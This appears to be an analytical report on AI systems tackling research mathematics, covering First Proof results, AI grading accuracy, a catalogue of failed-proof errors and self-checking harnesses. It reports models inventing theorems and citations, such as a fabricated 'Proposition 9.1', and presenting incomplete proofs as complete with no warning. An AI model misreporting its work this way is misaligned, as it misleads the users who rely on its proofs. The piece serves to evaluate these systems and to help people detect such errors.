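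| Humanize | 0 | Not in the release | Not in the release |

Separating the scores makes the results much easier to interpret, because the June grading would have put problems with citations and readability together under "minor revisions". GPT-6 Astra had seven correct answers but only four with adequate citations, so at least three of its correct proofs would have needed better references before a mathematician could publish them. ProofCouncil's answers were usually correct but often hard to read.

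Citations seem to have improved since June, when the referees found a missing or wrong reference in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers and in six of ProofCouncil's nine. The comparison is rough because a referee may call citations adequate while noting a small fault. But the change is large, and First Proof also concluded that frontier models now cite the literature substantially better.

Averaging referees' scores is reasonable for opinions about writing but less suitable for correctness, because a referee who has found a real counterexample is right even if the others noticed nothing. Suppose three referees can each give a proof any score from −1 to 1. If two give it 1 and the third gives it −0.5, the average is 0.5 and the proof counts as correct. If the third gives it −1, the average falls to 0.33 and the proof fails. An editor who reads the reports can catch a valid objection that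 the average hides, and First Proof published the reports alongside the scores.

The five systems faced the same problems, but the gaps between their scores are still hard to explain. ProofCouncil got nine right, and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Some of that difference may come from a stronger or more varied set of models rather than from the harness. First Proof lists GPT-6 Astra Pro among ProofCouncil's base models, along with models from Anthropic and Google, while the direct test used GPT-6 Astra without the Pro. MerLean was also built on GPT-6 Astra, together with another OpenAI model, and got only four right, so a harness can evidently make a good model do worse, or at least fail to make it better.

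Luck could also explain a lead of two. We can compare the systems only on problems that one solved and the other missed. GPT-6 Astra missed three problems and ProofCouncil missed one. If Astra also missed the problem that ProofCouncil missed, ProofCouncil won on two problems and lost on none, which would happen 25% of the time if each win were a coin toss. If Astra solved that problem, ProofCouncil won on three and lost on one, and it would do at least that well 31% of the time by chance. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, though ProofCouncil also led in June.

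Humanize's score of zero is more informative. The referees found major errors in every one of its answers and generally thought it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months that the research organisation Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. The gap in this test is too wide to be explained by chance. But Humanize was the only open-weight entrant, and it used one model in one harness. It would take several more entrants to show that open-weight models are generally weaker.

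### Did the systems improve between June and October?

OpenAI's entry went from five correct answers to seven, and ProofCouncil went from six to nine. The number of problems that at least one system solved rose from seven to ten. Including a fifth system hardly affects that last figure, since ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten.

Even nine correct answers out of ten leave a wide 95% confidence interval. As before, this treats the problems as a random sample from a large pool, with p the share of the pool that ProofCouncil would solve. The lower end is the value of p at which a score of nine or ten would occur 2.5% of the time, so 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p is about 0.555. The upper end is the value at which a score of nine or less would occur 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p is about 0.997.

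| Score | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |

ProofCouncil's score of nine is therefore good evidence that it can solve more than half of such problems, but GPT-6 Astra could have scored seven even if its true success rate were little more than a third.

The intervals for June and October overlap heavily, so the difference between the two months could be due to chance. A more direct calculation supports this. OpenAI's two entries had a total of 12 correct answers on 20 problems. If those 12 had been spread over the 20 problems at random, seven or more would have been in October about a third of the time. ProofCouncil had 15 correct answers, and nine or more would have been in October about 15% of the time. The two results also aren't independent evidence,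 because ProofCouncil relies on OpenAI's models.

This calculation assumes that the two sets of problems were equally hard, and nobody knows whether they were. First Proof raised the limit on the human proofs from 8 pages to 12, which should have allowed harder problems. But length is a poor guide to difficulty, since Larry Guth's proof for Problem 4 fitted within the June limit and no system came close to solving the problem. Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi it was unclear whether the unsolved June problems were harder than the others. She thought the unsolved ones tended to be further from the existing literature in their subject or ideas. If the October problems were closer to published work, the scores would have gone up without any improvement in the systems.

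The pass mark also changed between June and October. In June, a proof passed if the referees would trust a specialist to repair it without checking the repair themselves. In October, it passed if its correctness score was at least 0.5. A proof with a small but real gap could pass under one standard and fail under the other. October's negative scores for wrong answers may also have led some systems to withhold correct proofs.

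Even so, the systems probably improved. Both returning entrants used newer models and did better, and a longer page limit is no obvious reason to expect easier problems. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine and predict a perfect score for early 2027.

First Proof could get a much better estimate of progress by including one old system in each new round. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had also attempted the October problems and solved four, the new model's score of seven would look like real progress. If it had solved seven, the October problems would have suited OpenAI's models better than the June ones did. Running the newer models on the June problems is less useful, because the solutions are now public.

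### How well AI graders agree with people

Thirty referees spent two days grading 39 proofs. Many other tests of AI mathematics produce far more proofs than experts could read, so their organisers use a language model to grade the proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such grades match a mathematician's.

The Ramanujan Challenge ran in July and August 2026 and was open to anyone. The organisers asked for proofs of ten formulas for constants such as π. A computer can check these formulas to many decimal places, but that doesn't prove them. The organisers had unpublished proofs of eight, and the other two were conjectures. Participants sent 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. The challenge provides little evidence about unaided AI, because people chose the tools, guided them and decided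 what to send. It is useful here because a person and several AI graders judged the same proofs.

After removing older versions of the same work, the team had 137 submissions on the eight solved questions. A mathematician familiar with the questions judged each written proof as correct, partial or having major issues. A proof was partial if it made a meaningful step towards the result or had a gap that was not central. The totals were 54 correct, 30 partial and 53 with major issues.

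Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then graded the same proofs in two ways. In the simpler version, the model received the submission and the problem and gave a verdict. In the other version, the model first worked through a pipeline:

1. A program runs the submitted code, builds any formal proof and records what happens.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems, and another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material.
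3. An agent compares the two summaries and lists the conflicts between them.
4. The grader reads the summaries along with the submission and gives its verdict.

The team capped the spending on each verdict so that the pipeline would not win just by using more computing power. The table shows the pooled results for written proofs.

| | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the mathematician | 66.2% | 63.3% |
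| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| False acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Correct proofs that the AI marked down | 28.4% | 35.8% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Graders who assigned the three verdicts at random, in the same proportions as here, would agree about a third of the time. A kappa of 0.50 means that the AI graders' agreement was halfway between that rate and full agreement. Sonnet had the highest agreement, at 73.7% without the pipeline, and Luna had the lowest, at 59.1%.

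The pipeline made the AI graders stricter on written proofs but not more accurate. They accepted fewer bad proofs and marked down more good ones. On code, it did make them more accurate. Their agreement with the human verdict rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, and false acceptances fell from 23.6% to 11.7% of verdicts. Without the pipeline, they agreed with the human verdict on code no more often than someone who marked every submission partial.

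A false acceptance happens when a grader passes a proof that is wrong. The 7.1% figure understates how common this was because it is a share of all verdicts, including those on correct proofs, which no grader can falsely accept. Among the proofs that the mathematician had not judged correct, the AI graders passed about 12% without the pipeline and 8% with it. About one in five of the proofs that an AI grader passed were ones the mathematician had not judged correct, and the pipeline reduced this to about one in six. Most of these were partial proofs, and outright failures made up only about 4% of the AI graders' passes without the pipeline.

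Error rates like these would narrow the gaps between systems' benchmark scores. Suppose they applied to a First Proof round, and one system submitted nine correct proofs and one faulty one. An AI grader without the pipeline would pass about 6.6 of them on average. It would pass about 1.2 from a system that submitted ten faulty proofs. The true gap of nine would shrink to about 5.4, making strong systems look worse than they are and weak ones better. The systems would usually still rank in the right order, but with only ten problems, a small lead would often disappear.

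The human verdicts in this study are also an imperfect standard. One mathematician judged all 137 proofs, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. If two experts agreed only 80% of the time, an AI grader that agreed 66% of the time would be doing fairly well. The mathematician also read AI-written summaries and used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, while assessing the solutions. This may have made the human verdicts more like those of the AI graders, in which case the true agreement is lower. Sorani and colleagues also collected verdicts from Claude Opus 5 but did not analyse them, so a different model might grade better than the three in the table.

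*SnapJudge* (2026) tested an AI grader on a narrower task, using GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the severity of faults in proofs from papers withdrawn from ICLR, a machine learning conference. Reviewers had found a flaw in some of the proofs and described others as correct. If you pick one proof from each group at random, the probability that the model rated the flawed one as worse is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model was told that every proof had a problem and asked to find the faults. Its ratings can therefore help an expert decide which proofs to check first, but not which to accept.

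An AI grader can also go wrong by relying too much on a model answer. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared machine-written proofs with published human ones, and two experts checked the errors it reported. They confirmed 26 and overturned three. In those three cases, the statement was only about squares, but the human proof also covered cubes, and the judge marked the AI proofs down for leaving out the cubes. The judge was usually right about the errors it reported, but the experts' check gives little information about how many it missed. The same kind of mistake could be common with research problems, since the June systems solved several of them differently from the human authors.

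These results are a reason to keep AI-graded scores separate from human ones. *Continual Graph Memory* reports that its harness, Ansatz, passed on all ten June problems, four more than the best system in the official test. But a language model accepted nine of those proofs, and the tenth pass was for a partial answer to Problem 3. The paper warns that these outcomes differ from expert validation. Ansatz may well be better than ProofCouncil, but we can't conclude that from the two totals.

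*PACE* (2026), which tests an AI agent on open conjectures, has a language model and a human reviewer score the same work from 0 to 7 and reports the two scores separately, so readers can compare them. First Proof's public records would allow a similar comparison for research proofs. Anyone could give an AI grader the 39 proofs from June and compare its verdicts with the editors' decisions, as long as the grader has no web access and so can't look up the referee reports.

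## Finding what is wrong with a failed proof

The referees failed 22 of the 39 proofs they graded in June 2026. Anyone who uses these systems has to find errors without a panel of referees, so it helps to know what kinds the referees found. Abouzaid and colleagues published a summary of the objections to each proof. The table sorts the failures by main fault and gives the problem numbers for each system.

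| Main fault | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a published result that does not exist, does not apply or is weaker than claimed | 8 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| Leaves the hard step unproved | 4, 10 | 5, 8 | 8, 10 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Makes a false claim of its own | None | None | None | 1, 3, 4, 8 |
| Proves a different theorem | None | 4, 10 | None | None |
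| Starts from a wrong definition | None | None | None | 10 |

Several answers have more than one fault, so another reader might classify a few of them differently. In nine of the 22 answers, the hard step rests on a source that doesn't support it. These nine, which include all of ChatGPT's failures, are the six in the top row, ChatGPT's answers to Problems 8 and 10, and Momus's answer to Problem 10.

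The organisers also noticed that the systems tended to work out routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult steps. Deciding which step should be hard and starting there is therefore usually a faster way to find the error than reading the proof from start to finish.

### An invented theorem

Larry Guth's Problem 4 concerns maps from one four-dimensional box, R, to another, S. The map must cover S once, counting overlaps with a sign, and must never increase the area of a surface. From shortest to longest, the sides of R are R₁ to R₄, and the sides of S are S₁ to S₄. Guth asked for a proof that there is a constant k > 0 such that whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, either R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄. In other words, if R is very thin in one direction, it has to be large in others.

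This is easy for maps that stretch or shrink each side by a fixed factor. Suppose the map stretches the shortest side tenfold. A rectangle with one edge in that direction would grow in area unless its other edge shrank to a tenth of its length or less. So each of the other sides of R must be at least ten times as long as the matching side of S, and R₃R₄ is at least 100 times S₃S₄. But a map can also fold and twist the box. This argument doesn't cover those maps, so Guth needed a new topological one.

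ChatGPT's answer relies on a "Quoted Theorem", which it credits to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. The paper is real but contains no such statement. The quoted theorem is essentially the problem itself, so the rest of the proof is trivial and logically valid. A reader who trusted the citation would find nothing wrong.

All three referees caught the invented theorem. A reader who doesn't know Guth's work could catch it too, by writing the quoted theorem and the problem in the same notation and comparing them. If the two nearly match, the whole proof depends on the citation, and the next step is to look up the proposition in the cited paper. The reader could also ask why a specialist would describe a problem as unsolved in print if he had already solved it in his own paper.

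The number of tokens a system produces is another clue. ChatGPT produced about 30,000 on Problem 4, including its reasoning. That is half as many as on Problem 7, a problem its authors had solved within hours. ProofCouncil, which mainly calls the same model, produced about 6.4 million tokens on Problem 4, and its output made clear that it had not proved the result.

### Lemmas credited to the wrong papers

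An invented lemma is harder to spot than an invented theorem because it looks like just one of several results the proof uses. Problem 3, on weighted coin flips, was to determine when the sum reaches its average p with probability at least p. Two or three coins are enough to show where this fails. If p is between 1/2 and 1, the sum of two coins with weight 1/2 each reaches p only if both are heads, which has probability p², less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, the sum of three coins of equal weight reaches p only with two or more heads. For p = 0.4, the probability of that is 0.352, which is less than p.

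The hard part is showing that the inequality holds for smaller p. ChatGPT's attempted proof for every p up to 1/3 relies on two lemmas. One compares a sum with unequal weights to a plain average of coin flips, and the other estimates how often such an average reaches its mean. ChatGPT cited publications for both lemmas, but those publications don't contain them. Replacing the strict inequality in the comparison lemma with a non-strict one gives a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open.

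Moonshot's answer also rests on a comparison lemma and a mean-tail estimate that it wrongly presents as consequences of the literature. The referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma.

A reader can test a lemma like this on small cases. If it is supposed to hold for any number of coins, it must hold for two or three, and a short program can try thousands of weights. Such a search can refute a lemma but not prove it. If the lemma survives, the reader can also check what else it would imply. If two cited lemmas would settle a question that specialists consider open, at least one of them probably isn't in the literature.

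A false lemma also leaves every later result that relies on it unproven, even if the later reasoning is sound. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a tool that reviews each result in a manuscript separately, then follows the dependencies between them. In a deliberately faulty example, the tool marks a theorem as affected by an error in Lemma 2, even though the theorem would be correct if its premises were. A reader can do the same on paper by listing the lemmas the main theorem needs and checking those first.

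A real theorem can be just as misleading if its conditions don't hold. For Problem 2, Momus appealed directly to Richard Schwartz's theorem on paper Möbius bands. That theorem applies to strips that bend without stretching, but the maps in the problem stretch some edges and shrink others.

ProofCouncil's mistake on Problem 8 was less obvious. It cited two works for a claim that is probably true but unproved. One proves only a special case of the claim, and the other is irrelevant.

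### "Almost everywhere" and "everywhere"

Current AI systems often cite a real result and treat it as stronger than it is, according to Scientific American. For example, ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 fails because of one word.

The problem describes a quantity that varies along an interval, like the temperature along a rod. Random noise disturbs it at every point, and it gets an extra push wherever it equals zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which is fairly easy, and then had to show that there is no other.

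For this, ChatGPT cited a result about absolute continuity. Roughly, absolute continuity here means that if the equilibrium gives a set of states probability zero, the system has no chance of being in that set later. The actual result applies to almost every starting state, meaning all except a set with probability zero under the equilibrium, but ChatGPT cited it as if it applied to every starting state.

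A much simpler system shows why this matters. A counter sits on the line from 0 to 1. From any point except 0, it jumps to a random point on the line, with all points equally likely. From 0, it never moves. The uniform distribution is an equilibrium, and absolute continuity holds from every starting point except 0. But "always at 0" is a second equilibrium. Excluding it would take a theorem about every starting point, because a theorem about almost every starting point can leave out 0, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

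ChatGPT's proof therefore assumed the hard part at the decisive step instead of proving it. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, but ChatGPT had itself described absolute continuity from every point as the "key point", so a reader could know where to look. The best check is to copy the cited theorem word for word beside the sentence that uses it. This makes obvious the small differences that are easy to miss from memory, such as "every" and "almost every", or "for all n" and "for large n". If the wording differs, the reader can ask what might happen in the excluded cases, as with the counter at 0.

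### Hard steps that the proof skips

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang set Problem 8, which is to determine whether a certain symmetry of a finite structure extends to a larger space containing that structure. A solver has to realise that the answer is yes, construct the extended map, and verify that it always sends points of the space to points of the space. Payne and Wang predicted that the verification was most likely to cause trouble. They gave an advanced system a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification. None of the four systems produced a complete proof.

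ChatGPT's answer to this problem is readable and covers easy material at length, but it has only one vague paragraph on the most important step. That paragraph relies on standard arguments, which the referees said were not sufficient, and cites important books and papers that have nothing to do with the claim.

A proof can look detailed and still leave out the whole argument. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39. Someone trying to prove that it is always prime could work through a dozen values and add that standard arguments cover the rest. That remark would replace the entire proof, and it would be wrong, since n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41².

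Readers can look for words like "standard", "well known" and "clearly", and compare the length of each step with how difficult it ought to be. If a proof has a page on an easy lemma and a sentence on the main claim, that sentence needs checking first. A reader who doesn't know which step is hard can ask what the proof does that earlier work didn't.

Momus's answer to Problem 6 skips the hard part by splitting the proof into cases, solving an easy one and finishing with an unjustified claim. Moonshot's answer to Problem 5 lists conditions that would guarantee a single equilibrium but doesn't show that any of them holds.

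The decision on Problem 10 was closer. The referees thought that both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT had a workable strategy, but that neither had properly proved the technical results it needed. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix ProofCouncil's version. The attempt could still give a specialist a useful head start, but a non-specialist could not complete it.

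### False answers, changed questions and wrong definitions

Momus tried to prove that the answer to Problem 1 is no, but the answer is yes. It made the same mistake on Problem 8. Mathematicians often try to prove false statements too. Sucharit Sarkar and his colleagues spent two or three hours trying to prove a false claim about the objects in Problem 7 before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. They gave up because the proof wouldn't work, whereas Momus produced a finished document.

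A reader who has a counterexample can use it to find the faulty line in a proof. Suppose someone offers a proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The claim fails at n = 40, so substituting 40 for n in each line will eventually produce a false statement. The mistake is at or just before the first false line.

If no counterexample is known, comparing several answers can help. The other three systems all answered yes to Problem 1, so a reader who doesn't know the subject could tell that at least one system was wrong. Runs of the same model can also disagree. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Claude Opus 4.6 proved the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. About 2% of its proofs contained errors, but it never failed on the same proposition in all three runs.

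Agreement between systems is weaker evidence, particularly if they share a base model. Moonshot runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the two made very similar false citations on Problem 3. A reader who took Moonshot's answer as independent confirmation of ChatGPT's would have been misled.

Some false claims fail a simple check of units. On the first page of its answer to Problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities about the boxes R and S. Doubling every side of both boxes multiplies the left side of each inequality by 2⁴ and the right side by 2⁵, so each inequality must fail at some size, whichever side is meant to be larger. Guth's own statement passes this test because doubling the sides multiplies both R₃R₄ and S₃S₄ by 4, and the powers in his other inequality add up to four on each side.

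Moonshot's answer to Problem 4 proves a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. The answer is long and develops an estimate that also appears in Guth's solution, but it never uses the estimate to prove anything. Its answer to Problem 10 also fails to address the question. A simpler example of this error is proving that there are infinitely many primes when asked to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7. Every line of such a proof may be right, so checking each line won't reveal the error. A reader can look for it by comparing the final theorem with the original question before reading the proof, checking for added assumptions and missing cases.

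A wrong definition changes the question less visibly. Problem 10 asks for a proof that certain algebras are "properly proximal", a technical property. Momus made up a definition of this term and used it in its proof. Similarly, if "prime" meant "odd", it would be easy to prove that 9 is prime, but the proof would not be about primes. Momus cited a paper to support its definition, but that paper came out before anyone had defined the concept for algebras this general. A reader could discover the error without following the proof, by looking up the real definition and checking that it is newer than the cited paper.

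### Borrowing without credit

The systems also used other people's work without acknowledging it, mostly in proofs that passed. On Problem 2, Moonshot and ProofCouncil both used Schwartz's argument and labels without crediting him. Moonshot's bibliography includes two early papers on Möbius bands, by Sadowsky and Wunderlich, but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited Schwartz only as background for the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed his argument. It also credited Sadowsky with a smooth construction that Halpern and Weaver first achieved in 1977.

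On Problem 1, Moonshot and ChatGPT left out closely related work by Dan Turetsky, whose paper on coding in automorphism groups shares several keywords with the problem. The referees couldn't tell whether the systems had used the paper or found a similar argument themselves. They considered the omission serious either way, because anyone writing a mathematical paper is expected to know the work closest to theirs.

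Unusual labels and terms are the easiest signs of copying to check. Schwartz's paper and ProofCouncil's proof both use the term "T-patterns". Searching for an unusual term like this along with the subject of the problem may turn up the source. Finding no match shows little, because a system can reword an argument completely.

The referees' notes on references show a contrast between proofs that passed and proofs that failed:

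| | Passed (17) | Failed (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant work missing | 10 | 5 |
| Reference wrong or unsupportive | 3 | 10 |

Two proofs that passed and two that failed had both faults, so they appear in both rows. Part of the contrast may come from how people referee, since a referee who has found a false lemma has little reason to list missing papers. But it makes sense that a system would do better when it has a suitable published argument to adapt, whether or not it credits the source, and would be more likely to cite something unsuitable when it has none.

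Asking for good references didn't solve the problem. Harvard FAS reports that all the systems had instructions to cite carefully, and the harnesses tried to check their citations. Checking that a paper exists would catch some invented references, but it would have passed the citation of Guth's paper in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4. A check for that kind of error has to compare the claim with the text of the source.

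### How many failures came with a warning

According to the editors' summaries, five of the 22 failed answers included a statement that they were incomplete: ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4, Moonshot's to Problem 5, and Momus's to Problems 2, 5 and 9. A stricter count would be four, because Momus's answer to Problem 9 is labeled partial at the start but much of it is written as if it were complete. A more generous count would be six, because Momus's answer to Problem 4 contains signs that the model had detected an error. The editors mention no warning in the other 16, but they don't always record whether an answer included one.

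Even five warnings may overstate how often the models recognised their own failures. The Momus team reported that its software had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some outputs after technical faults, but didn't list those outputs. Some of Momus's three warnings may therefore have come from the software rather than from the model's assessment of its proof. Excluding Momus, only two of 13 failed answers came with a warning.

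ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4 made some progress beyond the existing literature and included some of the ideas in Guth's solution. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, which the referees didn't think looked promising. But it made clear that it hadn't proved the main result, and this warning is useful because it shows a reader where the proof stops. Under the June rules, the answer received the same rating as ChatGPT's invented theorem.

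None of ChatGPT's five failures came with a recorded warning, and ChatGPT explicitly described its answer to Problem 5 as complete and unconditional. The prompt, whose wording OpenAI supplied, may partly explain this. It included instructions to work very hard and to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", so a model that couldn't find a proof couldn't return any answer without breaking them. The prompt also required "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, and in all five failures ChatGPT gave a citation where the argument needed a proof.

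That is suggestive, but the June test can't show that the prompt caused the false claims. The best comparison is with ProofCouncil and Moonshot, which relied mainly on the same model but used their own instructions. They gave warnings in two of their eight failures. If two warnings were placed at random among these 13 answers, there would be a 36% chance that ChatGPT had neither. The harnesses also differ from a direct call in many other ways, such as having components that criticise drafts.

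Models also made false claims under other prompts. The organisers' February trials produced confident but mostly wrong proofs, and Moonshot produced its false lemma on Problem 3 without OpenAI's prompt. The prompt probably made ChatGPT less likely to admit failure, but removing the sentence probably wouldn't have stopped it from inventing sources.

An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply, since ChatGPT's whole June run cost $117. Researchers could give the same model new problems under two prompts that differ only in whether they allow it to report a partial result. They could run each prompt several times and count the false claims, warnings and correct proofs. The correct proofs matter because a model allowed to report a partial result might also stop early on problems it could have solved.

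Daniel Litt, a mathematician, told Scientific American that students make errors without trying to, but that the models "are not very honest". He is right about the practical difference, since a student who can't prove a lemma will usually leave a visible gap, while ChatGPT often filled the gap with a citation. But the June results include only what the systems wrote, so they don't show whether the model had any internal sign that Proposition 9.1 was invented.

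### What the successful proofs did differently

ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 supplied the argument that ChatGPT had tried to replace with a citation. The sharp push at zero is too irregular for the usual methods. ProofCouncil split time into short intervals, estimated the effect of the push on each, and combined the estimates with a tool called the stochastic sewing lemma. This showed that the push is small enough to treat as a disturbance of a simpler equation whose equilibrium is known. ProofCouncil then deduced absolute continuity with respect to that equilibrium, and then uniqueness.

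All three referees called this proof essentially flawless, though they wanted clearer writing. ProofCouncil mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so that model can do more than its own failure on Problem 5 suggests. ProofCouncil's run on the problem cost $313, compared with $11 for the direct call. The extra drafting and criticism may have made the difference, but it may also have been luck, since each system had only one run.

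On Problem 3, ProofCouncil reduced the question to a colouring condition that turns out to be a case, in different notation, of the conjecture it had overlooked, the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least as many groups of k numbers have a non-negative sum as there are groups of k containing any one given number. A known partial result on the conjecture would have given ProofCouncil the human authors' theorem. ProofCouncil got its own new cases from a pairing argument.

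Three systems also solved Problem 9, which was to interpret certain coefficients by counting objects. Each found a different interpretation, and none matched the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the simplest, though less natural than the human version.

These proofs are good evidence that the systems can do more than copy. But Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that the systems tended to do best on problems whose structure resembled existing results. Problems 1 and 2 fit this pattern because each had a close precedent. Guth's problem, by contrast, needed a new idea, which no system found.

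Problem 10 doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its human proof adapts a published argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, so it also had a close precedent. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT found a workable strategy but couldn't carry out the technical steps, which don't transfer automatically. A similar proof seems to help a system choose an approach, but the system can still fail on the details. Conversely, a system solved Problem 5 even though the standard methods don't apply to it. Because there were only ten problems, the organisers' finding is best treated as a tendency.

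When a proof closely resembles an earlier one, a user has more reason to expect it to be correct, but also needs to be more careful about credit. Checking is also easier, because the reader can compare the two proofs and concentrate on the places where the new setting forces a change.

### Which faults remained in October

By October 2026, the best systems made fewer fatal errors, but First Proof's press release doesn't break down the remaining wrong answers by type. It reports better citations, which could mean that frontier models have stopped inventing theorems or only that they do it less often.

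Other evidence suggests that the crudest errors have become rarer. In ČT24's *Pokroky v AI přivádějí matematiky do „existenční krize“* (2026), Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, said that even the most advanced models had hallucinated constantly a year earlier, and that AI can now produce long chains of argument. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, an AI judge found no errors in Claude Fable 5.1's or GPT-6 Astra's proofs of all of Euclid's propositions.

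The Euclid experiment is a much easier test than research mathematics. The theorems are ancient and famous, and the models could cite only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions from a fixed list. This makes an invented source easy to catch, whereas a research proof can cite anything ever published. The experiment does suggest giving the system an approved list of results and requiring a proof of everything else. This precaution would be practical for a short lemma in a familiar area but too restrictive for a problem that needs an unexpected connection.

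Attribution and exposition still lagged behind correctness. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate more often than GPT-6 Astra's, which could come from its checking or from the other models it uses. But running the ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888, while calling GPT-6 Astra directly cost $36. Many users won't want to pay about fifty times as much for better citations. They can check the references themselves, although that takes time and access to the papers.

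A wrong proof could also be harder to find now than it was in June. If nine in ten answers are right, readers will be tempted to check less carefully, and the remaining errors may be subtler, such as a misplaced "everywhere" rather than an invented definition.

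## Letting the system check its own proofs

A harness can do part of the referees' work before anyone sees the proof, by having a model look for errors in each draft and then revising it. Aletheia's three components do this on a modest scale. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of the same loop, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, which competed in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). This version works entirely in prose, without Lean, other tools or internet access. The team released its code, training data and specially trained models, so the details are unusually easy to follow.

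### Drafting, checking and revising

The simplest version of the Nemotron system uses one model for every job:

1. The model writes 128 separate proofs of the problem.
2. The same model checks each proof up to 64 times, without seeing a reference solution. Each check ends in a score of 1 for a complete and correct proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with fatal errors. The harness throws away checks that end without a readable score, and it stops checking a proof after eight scores below 1.
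3. The harness accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks remain and every one of them gives a 1.
4. If no proof passes, the harness takes the 32 best-scoring proofs so far and gives them back to the model with criticisms from the checks. The model writes four new versions of each, which makes another 128 drafts, and these go through the same checks.
5. After at most eight rounds, the harness gives up looking for an acceptable proof and returns the one with the best score.

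One round can therefore involve more than 8,000 checks. Most wrong proofs need far fewer, because eight bad scores are enough to drop them.

Revision seems to matter more than the number of first drafts. The team tested the loop on 30 olympiad-level problems, using a version of Nemotron it had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded proofs that a judge rated highly. This version had an accepted proof for 7 problems after the first round and for 23 after the eighth. In a separate test with a looser acceptance rule, increasing the first drafts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof only from 13 to 14.

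For the olympiad, the team combined three versions of the model: the original, one trained with reinforcement learning and one fine-tuned on examples. More than half of those examples (236,360 of 414,890) showed how to check a proof, while only 14% showed how to write one from scratch. Each version wrote 128 first drafts, for a total of 384. The reinforcement-trained and fine-tuned versions then each scored every draft eight times, and a draft passed only if all 16 scores were 1. If none passed, the harness revised up to 16 of the best proofs and produced 192 new drafts.

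This search could end with up to three finalist proofs, one from each version. Each version then marked every finalist 16 times, scoring it out of 7 as an olympiad grader would. The harness submitted the proof with the highest average across its 48 marks. If proofs tied, it submitted the shorter one.

### How much an accepted proof is worth

How far to trust an accepted proof depends on the checker and on how often the writer is right. Let q be the share of drafts that are correct, a the rate at which the checker accepts correct proofs, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, which is the rate of false acceptance. Correct proofs that pass make up a share qa of all drafts, and wrong proofs that pass make up (1 − q)b. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is therefore

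qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 100 drafts are correct, it accepts 45 correct proofs and 5 wrong ones, so an accepted proof has a 90% chance of being correct. If only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones, and the chance falls to 50%. If only 1 is correct, the chance is about 8%. The checker is equally accurate in all three cases, but an accepted proof is less likely to be correct on a hard problem because fewer of the drafts are correct.

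When correct drafts are rare, reducing false acceptances helps more than reducing false rejections. Suppose one draft in ten is correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. An accepted proof then has a 50% chance of being correct. Halving the false acceptance rate to 5% raises that chance to 67%, while accepting every correct proof raises it only to 53%.

Moshkov and colleagues measured both rates on 300 proofs from their 30 test problems. A jury of three other models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) decided which proofs were correct. The published rates imply that about 123 were, or 41%. The last two columns apply the formula, first with that share and then with 10%.

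| Acceptance rule | Correct proofs accepted (a) | Wrong proofs accepted (b) | Chance that an accepted proof is correct | Same chance if 10% of drafts are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 checks | 77.2% | 31.6% | 63% | 21% |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 67% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 83% | 43% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 (used at the IMO) | 18.7% | 1.1% | 92% | 65% |
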